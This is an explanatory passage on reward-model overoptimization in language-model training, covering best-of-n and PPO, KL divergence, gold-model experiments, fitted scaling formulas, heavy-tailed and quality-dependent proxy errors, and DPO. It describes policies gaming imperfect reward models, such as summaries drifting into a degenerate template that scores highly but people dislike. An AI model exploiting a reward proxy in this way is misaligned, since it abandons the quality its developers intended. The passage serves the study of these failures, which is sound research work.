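# Whether reward-model ensembles and better labels prevent reward overoptimization or only delay it

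## Reward models, optimization pressure and experiments with a gold model

People cannot grade every response in a training run, so developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The responses improve at first, but with enough further optimization they often get worse while the scores keep rising. This failure is called reward-model overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives in its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

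A *reward model*, or *proxy*, scores the outputs of the language model being trained, which is called the *policy*. The proxy stands in for *true quality*, which is whatever the people who commissioned the labels wanted them to capture. Researchers can observe true quality only through human judges, checks or another stand-in. They have tried to make proxies more robust by combining several reward models, lowering scores that look uncertain, and collecting more, cleaner or fresher labels.

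### Preference labels and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged to be better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 such comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other, and most pairs went to a single labeller. The judgments were hard, so a single label is a noisy measure of quality. Two labellers who saw the same pair agreed 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on a subset they labelled themselves.

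The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s, turns these verdicts into scores. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and it assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, and the choice of zero is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries in their data.

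To build the reward model, they took a language model that they had already fine-tuned to write summaries and added an output layer that produces one number. For each labelled pair the training procedure computes both scores and then the loss

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)),

which is small when the preferred response has the clearly higher score and large when the order is wrong. Adjusting the weights to lower this loss over all pairs amounts to finding the scores under which the labels are most probable.

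The finished model can score any text, but little data supports its scores for text unlike anything the labellers saw. Stiennon and colleagues found some weak spots by testing their reward models on artificial summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version about three quarters of the time, while the larger reward model did so only about two thirds of the time. The same model scored a post's title printed twice above the title printed once in about four cases in ten. Such errors do little harm as long as the policy rarely writes text of this kind, but optimization changes what the policy writes.

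### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is *best-of-n*, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. There is no optimization at n = 1. A larger n applies more optimization but requires generating n responses for every one that the user sees.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores the whole response, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make responses with better-than-expected scores more likely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to pretrained language models. Later experiments usually used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. Stiennon and colleagues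 ran PPO for a million episodes, each consisting of one summary and its score.

They did not feed PPO the bare score. The full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting policy gave to it. The second term is the *KL penalty*, and β sets its strength. A response that has become much more probable than it used to be loses part of its score. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model had its training. The objective also has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, restate: the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability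 by e^(r/β) and rescales. As β shrinks, the probability gathers on the highest-scoring responses, whatever the reason for their high scores.

### What KL divergence measures

The average of that log ratio over the new policy's responses is the *KL divergence* of the new policy from the old. It measures how much more probable the new policy makes its own typical output than the old policy did. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. In an example from OpenAI, one samples from the starting policy until a response falls into a chosen set. The KL divergence of this procedure from the starting policy is the negative logarithm of the set's original probability. Accepting only one response in twenty gives a KL divergence of about 3 nats, and accepting one in 22,000 gives about 10. As *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes, the penalty is greatest for actions that the starting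 policy never takes.

KL divergence is the customary measure of *optimization pressure*, that is, of how far selection or training has moved the policy from its starting point. For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose every response that the policy might write is ranked by its proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank u of a single random draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while the highest of n draws has the density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is the average logarithm of this density over the responses that best-of-n keeps, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.2 nats for the best of 8, 3.2 for the best of 64, 5.2 for the best of 512, and 10 for the best of 60,000. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats, so best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to apply strong pressure.

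Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a policy has only two possible answers, which are equally likely, and one scores higher than the other. Best-of-n can at most choose the better answer every time, which is 0.69 nats from the starting policy, yet the formula grows without limit as n grows. The formula is nearly right when each response is so improbable that n draws seldom contain the same text twice. Paragraph-length responses normally satisfy this condition, but one-word answers may not.

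A more serious problem is that KL divergence does not measure optimization in the same way for best-of-n and PPO. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on summarization and similar tasks could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses produces about the same KL divergence but a different amount of optimization. Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses only by selecting on the proxy score. PPO moves the policy through a long series of updates, and some of that movement changes the text in ways that don't affect the score but still adds to the KL divergence.

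In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how PPO and best-of-n differ. Under PPO without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and quality improved and later declined at much higher KL values than under best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar difference using human judges. At the same average reward, the two methods produced summaries of similar quality, but the PPO policy was farther from the initial policy. KL can therefore be used to rank runs of one method by how much optimization they have had, but not to compare a PPO run with a best-of-n run. Gao and colleagues found the methods more alike when they plotted quality against the proxy score, though PPO still showed a larger gap between proxy score and quality at first and reached a higher maximum quality later.

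### A decline measured with human judges

Human judgments provided the first evidence that true quality rises and then falls under optimization. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with PPO against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model, varying β to change the amount of optimization. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Under light optimization, the labellers' preference for the policy's summaries rose, as the reward model predicted. With more optimization, it fell below the prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

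The summaries from the far end of the curve, at a KL divergence of 250 nats, are clearly bad. (The team's final policies were at 14 and 18 nats.) For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the optimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continues with a string of question marks, an insult and a plea for help. Summaries of different posts, about a broken fridge or a roommate's rent, follow almost the same template. The policy had settled on a style that this reward model scored highly and that people disliked. Its output was not random, since the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

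*Overoptimization* is the stage at which more optimization raises the proxy score but lowers true quality. The *peak* is the optimization pressure at which true quality is highest, just before that stage. The *overstatement* is the proxy score minus the true quality of the selected response. It can be positive well before the peak, while the proxy score and true quality are both still rising, so it does not by itself mean that true quality has fallen.

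In the same paper, a cruder proxy did worse: ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When the team used best-of-n to select for ROUGE, with n as high as 2,048, the labellers' preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level than it did with reward models. The pattern has persisted since the models of 2020. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training with human feedback, describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while evaluations on other tasks peak and then decline.

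### A gold model in place of people

Human curves like this one are convincing but coarse, because measuring them precisely takes so many labels. Estimating a preference rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons. Measuring ten reward models at ten levels of optimization pressure each would take 250,000, nearly four times the whole data set of Stiennon and colleagues, which took thousands of hours to label. The differences of interest may be smaller than a percentage point or two, and halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons. Gao and colleagues also cite the number of labels needed for accurate preference rates, the small size of the effects, and the many measurements needed to fit a curve.

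They avoided this by replacing the people with a *gold model*, a fixed reward model whose score counts as true quality in the experiment. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow written instructions. The policy, which usually had 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the response with the higher score was labeled "preferred". This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held back a tenth for validation and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded how the gold score, which was not used in the optimization, changed as the pressure increased.

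The labels contain no random mistakes, because the response with the higher gold score won every time, however small the difference. Human judges may disagree over a close pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula itself allows the weaker response to win sometimes. (The team had tried drawing the labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.) So if the gold score falls in this experiment, mistaken labels cannot be the cause. The proxy learned from correct labels and still failed to reproduce the gold model's scores on the responses that optimization found.

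The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The curves were regular enough for Gao and colleagues to fit simple formulas to them. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a better position and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

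The regular pattern appears in averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are more erratic. In one example, a proxy with only 12 million parameters selected among responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a passage about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model, slightly above the sponge. The gold model is itself only another reward model, and few people would agree with it that the pothole answer is better than "A sponge".

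Gao and colleagues also used this setup to test a KL penalty, which most of their PPO runs lacked. At a given KL divergence, adding the penalty and varying its strength raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty also made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, much like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty guards against overoptimization by limiting how far the policy is optimized against the proxy, without making the proxy more accurate.

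Changes to the proxy had more effect. Larger reward models, and reward models trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores and less decline. Does a better proxy prevent the fall in true quality, or only move it to a higher optimization pressure?

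## How to tell prevention from delay on a measured curve

Gao and colleagues found that two fitted numbers describe each of their gold-score curves, and from these numbers one can calculate where the decline begins. They measured optimization pressure as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed

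R(d) = d(α − βd),

and under PPO it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the average gold score relative to the starting policy's, so R = 0 at d = 0. α controls the initial gain, and β controls the loss that builds up against it. This β is a fitted coefficient, not the strength of the KL penalty, which papers also call β. Each proxy has its own α and β, and the values for best-of-n are not comparable with those for PPO.

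### Where the peak lies

A curve peaks where its slope reaches zero. The best-of-n curve has the slope α − 2βd, so its peak and the gold score there are

d* = α/(2β), R(d*) = α²/(4β).

In nats, the peak lies at α²/(4β²). Halving β therefore doubles the highest attainable gold score and moves the peak to four times the KL divergence. The PPO curve has the slope α − β − β log d, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), R(d*) = βd*.

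Both results hold for any positive α and β. The loss eventually exceeds the gain however small β is, because d² grows faster than d and log d grows without limit. If β is zero, both curves become the straight line R = αd, which never turns down. Under these formulas, a repair that lowers β only delays the decline unless it brings β to zero.

### How well the formulas hold

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula accurately predicted the new part of the curve. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to existing data, since they could not have adjusted it to data they didn't have.

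The PPO formula has weaker support. It was chosen from several candidates and checked by fitting the early part of each curve and extrapolating to the rest. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, which cannot be right. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but makes the extrapolations substantially worse.

A recent theoretical result explains the linear term and confirms the flaw. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider gold scores that are normally distributed under the starting policy, with standard deviation σ. They show that a policy at KL divergence K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 in average gold score, for every positive t. The t that makes this bound smallest gives

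gain ≤ σ√(2K) = 1.41σd.

No proxy can exceed this limit, so the gold score can rise at most in proportion to d. Aouad and colleagues also ran a larger version of the gold-model experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. They fitted the highest gold score that each proxy reached, so they did not test the formula for the decline.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Under PPO, α was almost the same for every size, so the advantage of larger proxies came almost entirely from a smaller β, which counts as delay by the algebra above. If the logarithmic trend continued, β would reach zero at some finite size, but the experiments stop at 3 billion parameters and cannot show whether β would level off first. The coefficients changed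 less regularly with the number of labels.

The KL penalty's resemblance to early stopping is consistent with this. A run that settles before d* shows no decline, but the same proxy would still produce one if training went further.

Neither formula can hold at extreme optimization pressure. With α = 1, halving β from 0.25 to 0.125 moves the predicted PPO peak from d = 20 to d = 1,100 and raises the gold score there from 5 to 137. Gao and colleagues scaled gold scores to a standard deviation of one, and no response is 137 standard deviations better than average. The best-of-n formula predicts gold scores that fall without limit, but best-of-n cannot return a response worse than the worst one the starting policy generates. Both formulas describe the measured range well, but extrapolating them cannot prove what happens in the limit.

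### A search that stops too early

Suppose a proxy has α = 1 and β = 0.25 under best-of-n, and that a repair halves β to 0.125. The formula then gives these gold scores:

| n | KL (nats) | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 0.80 | 1.85 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0.00 | 2.00 (peak) |
| 200 billion | 25 | −1.25 | 1.88 |

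The repair moves the peak in gold score from 4 nats to 16, so it only delays overoptimization. An experimenter who stops at n = 12,500 could mistake this for prevention, because the gold score under the original proxy has by then fallen a fifth below its peak while the score under the repaired proxy is still rising. Reaching the repaired proxy's peak would take 24 million responses per prompt, which is impractical.

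A curve that is still rising puts an upper limit on β. If α = 1 and the curve is rising at 8.4 nats, the peak must lie further out, so β must be below 0.17. Extending the search to n = 60,000 lowers that limit only to 0.16 and takes almost five times as many samples. The shape of the curve is more informative. Dividing the formula by d gives R/d = α − βd, a straight line that slopes downward whenever β is positive. For the repaired proxy, R/d falls from 1 to 0.64 by n = 12,500, so a fit would reveal the decline well before it starts, if the formula continues to hold.

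Without a formula for the curve, no search can rule out a later decline. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove this for best-of-n in *Whether or Where?* by ordering the starting policy's responses by proxy score and considering their average quality at each rank. Best-of-n depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/n of that ordering. If the proxy is reliable except for the top one in a million responses, which are bad, the chance of drawing one of them with n = 12,500 is about 1.2%, too little to show in an average, but drawing one is a near certainty with n = 24 million. Gui and colleagues show that any curve measured up to some largest n is compatible, to within any margin, with an eventual return to the quality of a random draw.

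For example, they simulated best-of-n selection on the sum of a bounded true quality and a random error. They drew the errors from Student's t-distributions, which produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution does, especially with few degrees of freedom. In theory, true quality eventually falls back to its starting average under every one of these error distributions. The decline was visible by n = 512 with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, but with 30, true quality rose over the whole range.

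### Decline removed, plateau and peak moved

A repair can have three outcomes at pressures where the original proxy would have made things worse:

- *Decline removed*: true quality keeps rising with more optimization and never turns down.
- *Plateau*: true quality levels off and stays level, so further optimization is wasted but harmless.
- *Peak moved*: true quality still rises and then falls, but the fall begins at a higher pressure.

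Removing the decline or replacing it with a plateau counts as prevention, while moving the peak to higher optimization pressure counts as delay. An experiment can support a claim of prevention only up to the highest pressure it tested. It must also show a decline with the original proxy in that range, since otherwise there was no decline to prevent.

An imperfect proxy can produce a rising curve, a plateau, or a peak and decline, depending on how common its extreme errors are. Gui and colleagues assume that true quality is bounded and that the proxy's errors are unrelated to it. Under these assumptions, best-of-n keeps improving true quality if the errors are normally distributed. Quality plateaus if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose extremes are somewhat more common, and it peaks and returns to the starting average if extreme errors are more common still. Mixing even a small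 share of this last kind of error into a well-behaved distribution causes the return, and a smaller share only postpones it.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the best-of-n curve: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. It states as a theorem that true quality can turn at most once as n grows, which is too strong as a general claim. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than the curve of average true quality against proxy rank. If the proxy-rank curve turns twice, the best-of-n curve can too, so an observed decline is not always permanent.

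A plateau is the easiest outcome to misjudge, because every smooth peak is nearly flat around its maximum. In the worked example, the original proxy stays within 1% of its best gold score from n = 70 to n = 340, and the repaired proxy stays within 1% of its best from about n = 1.2 million to about n = 700 million. Measurements taken only within either range would look like a plateau.

Gui and colleagues guard against the opposite mistake of reading a decline into noise. They count a curve as declining only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop from its best n to its largest n lies entirely above zero, after correcting for having chosen the best n after seeing the data. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and a reward model from the Tulu 3 project selected among them. The experiment needed no gold model because the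 answers could be checked for correctness. The share of correct answers was highest at n = 64 and 0.5 percentage points lower at n = 256, but the interval for that drop ran from −1.2 to 2.2 points. The data therefore fit a plateau, a small decline or a small gain.

When the researchers gave the reward model only the answers, the peak moved the wrong way, to n = 4, and accuracy then fell by 6 points (interval 3.2 to 8.8). The missing questions were probably not the only cause, because this condition also changed the chat format of the reward model's input, and masking the questions while keeping the format produced no clear decline.

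They also examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the responses in the top eighth by proxy score were worse than average. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, performance clearly peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 points by n = 32. With three others, performance was already falling at n = 2, and the losses reached 8 to 17 points. The formula of Gao and colleagues, with a positive α, does not describe a curve that falls from the start. The rarity of decline in these data is also weak evidence about stronger optimization, since n = 32 is only 2.5 nats.

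### Why a smaller overstatement is not enough

A repair can bring the proxy score closer to true quality without changing where true quality peaks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant. This proxy overstates the quality of every response but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n selects the same response it would select using true quality. Removing the constant would correct the scores without improving the selected response.

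The same separation appears in the best-of-n formula. Gao and colleagues could not fit the proxy score satisfactorily, but it grew roughly in proportion to d. If the proxy score is γd, the overstatement is

γd − d(α − βd) = (γ − α)d + βd².

The gold score's peak depends on α and β but not on γ. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, lowering γ from 1.5 to 1.2 cuts the overstatement at n = 12,500 from 3.6 to 2.7, but the gold score still peaks at n = 150.

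Overstatement also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving all of a proxy's scores changes the overstatement but not the selected response, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. Gao and colleagues therefore set the starting policy's average to zero on every reward model and rescaled the proxies before comparing them. Overstatement can also grow for as long as the proxy score rises, even if true quality levels off and never falls. To distinguish prevention from delay, one has to measure true quality at increasing pressure.

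### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

The decline also appears in methods that don't train a reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is based on the exact solution for training with a KL penalty. That solution can be rearranged to give a reward model for any policy, in which a response's score is the penalty strength times the log ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the original model. DPO puts this implicit score into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference labels.

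Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then judged how often the policies' summaries beat those in the data set. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased under all three methods. Some runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter policies moved furthest from their starting point and began to decline almost at once.

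With the win rate in place of the gold score, the PPO formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d = √KL, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The results therefore support measuring pressure as √KL but don't show which of the two formulas is better. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points near 50%, and small differences in shape would be hard to detect.

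The implicit reward model has its own weakness, because the labels constrain only the responses that appear in them. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats A and B equally. A policy that chooses each of them half the time does this, but so does one that always writes C, which has no labels. In small simulations, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the training data.

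The 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. But IPO also kept policies closer to their starting point than DPO did at the same penalty strength. IPO may therefore have prevented the decline, or the policy may not have moved far enough to reach its peak. A fairer test would weaken the penalty until the IPO policy moved at least as far from its starting point as the DPO policies that declined.

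## The argument that an imperfect proxy must eventually fail, and its exceptions

On the structural view, better reward models can only postpone overoptimization, because any imperfect proxy fails under enough optimization. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. A learned proxy contains errors, so for some responses its score differs from true quality.
2. Choosing responses by their proxy score favours those that the proxy scores too highly.
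3. As optimization pressure increases, errors contribute more and more to the winning scores, until further gains in score come at the expense of true quality.

If all three premises hold, true quality must eventually fall, and a better proxy only changes when it falls. Any reward model trained on a finite number of labels contains errors, and selecting for high scores tends to favour overrated responses, so scores overstate quality more as optimization gets stronger. Premise 3 is a much stronger claim, because a response can be worse than its score suggests and still be better than the one that weaker optimization would have selected. Whether true quality ever falls depends on how large the errors can get and how they relate to quality.

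### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the statistical relationship between a goal and a proxy for it:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise.
- *Extremal*: extreme proxy values occur under conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship. An instrument that reads wind speed correctly in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits.
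- *Causal*: intervening on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. A teacher who alters test scores makes them less informative without teaching anyone anything.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. In a well-known and possibly invented story, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the extremes. Their model supports this in the sense that extreme proxy values overstate the goal. But selecting for a high proxy value in the same model still raises the expected value of the goal, so the model does not show that the goal itself gets worse.

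Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret the two coefficients of their gold-score curves. The proxy score rises more steeply than the linear part of the gold score, whose slope is α, and they attribute this difference to the regressional effect. They attribute β, and with it the gold score's decline, mostly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is always good. Optimization then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen overlong answers in other experiments with the same prompts.

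"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" expects causal effects to look like regressional ones in its data. It considers its models too weak for adversarial strategies and warns that its formulas might break down for more capable systems. Attributing α and β to different kinds of error is also an interpretation, since the paper fitted both numbers to the overall curve and did not measure each kind of error separately.

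### Independent, normally distributed error

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is a score equal to X + Z, where X is true quality and Z is an error unrelated to it. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, the average true quality of responses with the score s is

E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the slope of true quality against the proxy score. With equal variances it is 0.5, so half of every gain in score is real. If the error variance falls to a quarter of the variance in quality, the slope rises to 1/1.25 = 0.8. True quality rises more slowly than the score in both cases, but it never turns down. With the standard deviation of true quality set to one, best-of-n gives these averages:

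| n | Proxy score, slope 0.5 | True quality, slope 0.5 | Proxy score, slope 0.8 | True quality, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 60,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At a slope of 0.5, the proxy's overstatement grows from 1.1 to 3.0, but every increase in n still improves the selected response. Premises 1 and 2 are true of this proxy and premise 3 is false, so imperfection alone does not imply a decline.

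For a policy trained to the exact optimum with a KL penalty, the gain in true quality is d when the slope is 0.5 and 1.26d when the slope is 0.8, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Less noise therefore means a higher α in the fitted formulas, while β is zero in both cases.

Gao and colleagues proved that the slope is nearly the same when true quality is normally distributed and the error is small and bounded. Since their own gold scores did fall, they concluded that their proxies' errors must have had another distribution or another cause.

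### Heavy-tailed error

Some kinds of error make a high score almost worthless as evidence of quality. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for financial returns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has a much lighter tail, then selecting responses above an ever higher threshold returns average quality to its starting level. Gui and colleagues' analysis found the same outcome for best-of-n.

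Whether a very high score indicates high quality depends on how likely large errors are. Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus an error, that quality is normal with a standard deviation of one, and that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A response can score above 10 because its error alone is above 10, which has a probability of one in a thousand, or because its quality and error are both above 5, which has a probability of about two in a billion. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to responses with huge errors and ordinary quality. If the error were also normal with a standard deviation of one, quality and error both above 5 would be about ten billion times as likely as an error above 10, and a very high score would usually indicate high quality as well as a large error.

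A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this failure. In the same example, one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above 100,000 in one response out of 10,000 also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that, however strong the penalty, some policy gets an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no improvement in true quality.

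Training may not find such a policy, because it has to produce responses that the starting policy almost never writes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case true quality might grow too. Bounding the reward rules out the problem, but it can introduce a new error where true quality is heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

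The exact solution for training with a KL penalty of strength β shows why the tail of the error distribution matters. It weights each response by e^(r/β). If the proxy reward r is the true quality X plus an error Z, this weight equals e^(X/β) times e^(Z/β). When X and Z are independent, the second factor does not change the distribution of X, so the policy has the same average quality as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. But the solution exists only if e^(Z/β) has a finite average, which is true at every β for normal errors and at no β for heavy-tailed ones.

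Laplace errors satisfy the condition only when the penalty is strong enough. Kwa and colleagues state that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit whenever error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound. This is slightly too broad, because Laplace errors are light-tailed by the paper's definition. The paper's corresponding theorem for selection above a threshold excludes Laplace errors, because it requires errors with thinner tails than any exponential.

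The reward models they tested did not appear to be heavy-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. No search can cover every possible text, so rarer and larger errors remain possible, but these results give no reason to attribute the declines measured in experiments to heavy tails.

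### Error that depends on quality

Independent error can at worst make optimization useless. If errors are equally likely to favour good and bad responses, a better response always has at least as high a chance of passing a given threshold as a worse one, so selection cannot push average quality below its starting level. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which overoptimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In the code-generation tests by Gui and colleagues, the highest-scoring responses were sometimes worse than average, which independent errors cannot cause, apart from sampling noise.

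Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments occurred because the proxy's error was not independent of response quality. Responses that a proxy overrates may share features that make them bad. The decline could also have other causes, such as heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models than in the open models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

Dependence between a proxy's errors and true quality can do damage even when the errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The proxy is exact except for middling responses, whose scores have a normal error with a standard deviation of two. Very strong selection then favors middling responses with large errors over excellent ones.

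If the errors instead affect poor responses, those with a quality between −2 and −1, average quality rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. Responses scoring above 2 are one in 34 and have an average quality of 1.6. Above 3, they are one in 300 and average 0.5. Above 5, they are about one in 9,500 and average −1.3, far worse than a random draw. Best-of-n can easily select this strongly. A proxy that is less reliable for bad responses than for good ones is enough to produce this pattern, even without a heavy tail or an average bias.

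### Missing features

An error can also depend on quality because the proxy leaves out part of what makes a response good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that use only some of the features that true quality depends on. Optimizing such a proxy can lead to arbitrarily low true quality, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) summarize the result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Gao and colleagues add that the loss occurs whatever the optimization method, and that their own curves closely resemble those from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments.

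For example, suppose a response of fixed length devotes a share a of its space to detail and the rest to explanation. Its true quality is log a + log(1 − a), but the proxy rewards only detail, so the proxy score rises whenever a does. Increasing a from 0.2 to 0.5 improves quality from −1.8 to −1.4, because the response had too little detail. Quality then falls to −2.4 at a = 0.9 and −4.6 at a = 0.99, and it keeps falling without limit as the explanation disappears.

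The example assumes that detail takes space from explanation and that losing explanation does more harm as less of it remains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result has similar conditions, which Skalse and colleagues describe as decreasing marginal utility (each further unit of a feature is worth less) and increasing opportunity cost (each further unit requires a greater sacrifice of other features). If a response could gain detail without losing explanation, the proxy would still be incomplete, but optimizing it would not reduce quality.

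When the conditions hold, premise 3 is true regardless of chance, since even a proxy that measured detail perfectly would produce the same decline. A repair would have to make the proxy sensitive to explanation to remove the decline.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues also proved a result that seems to support the structural view for nearly all proxies. They call a proxy *hackable* if one policy can have a higher average proxy score than another but lower average true quality. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and a change of policy that raises its average score never lowers average true quality.

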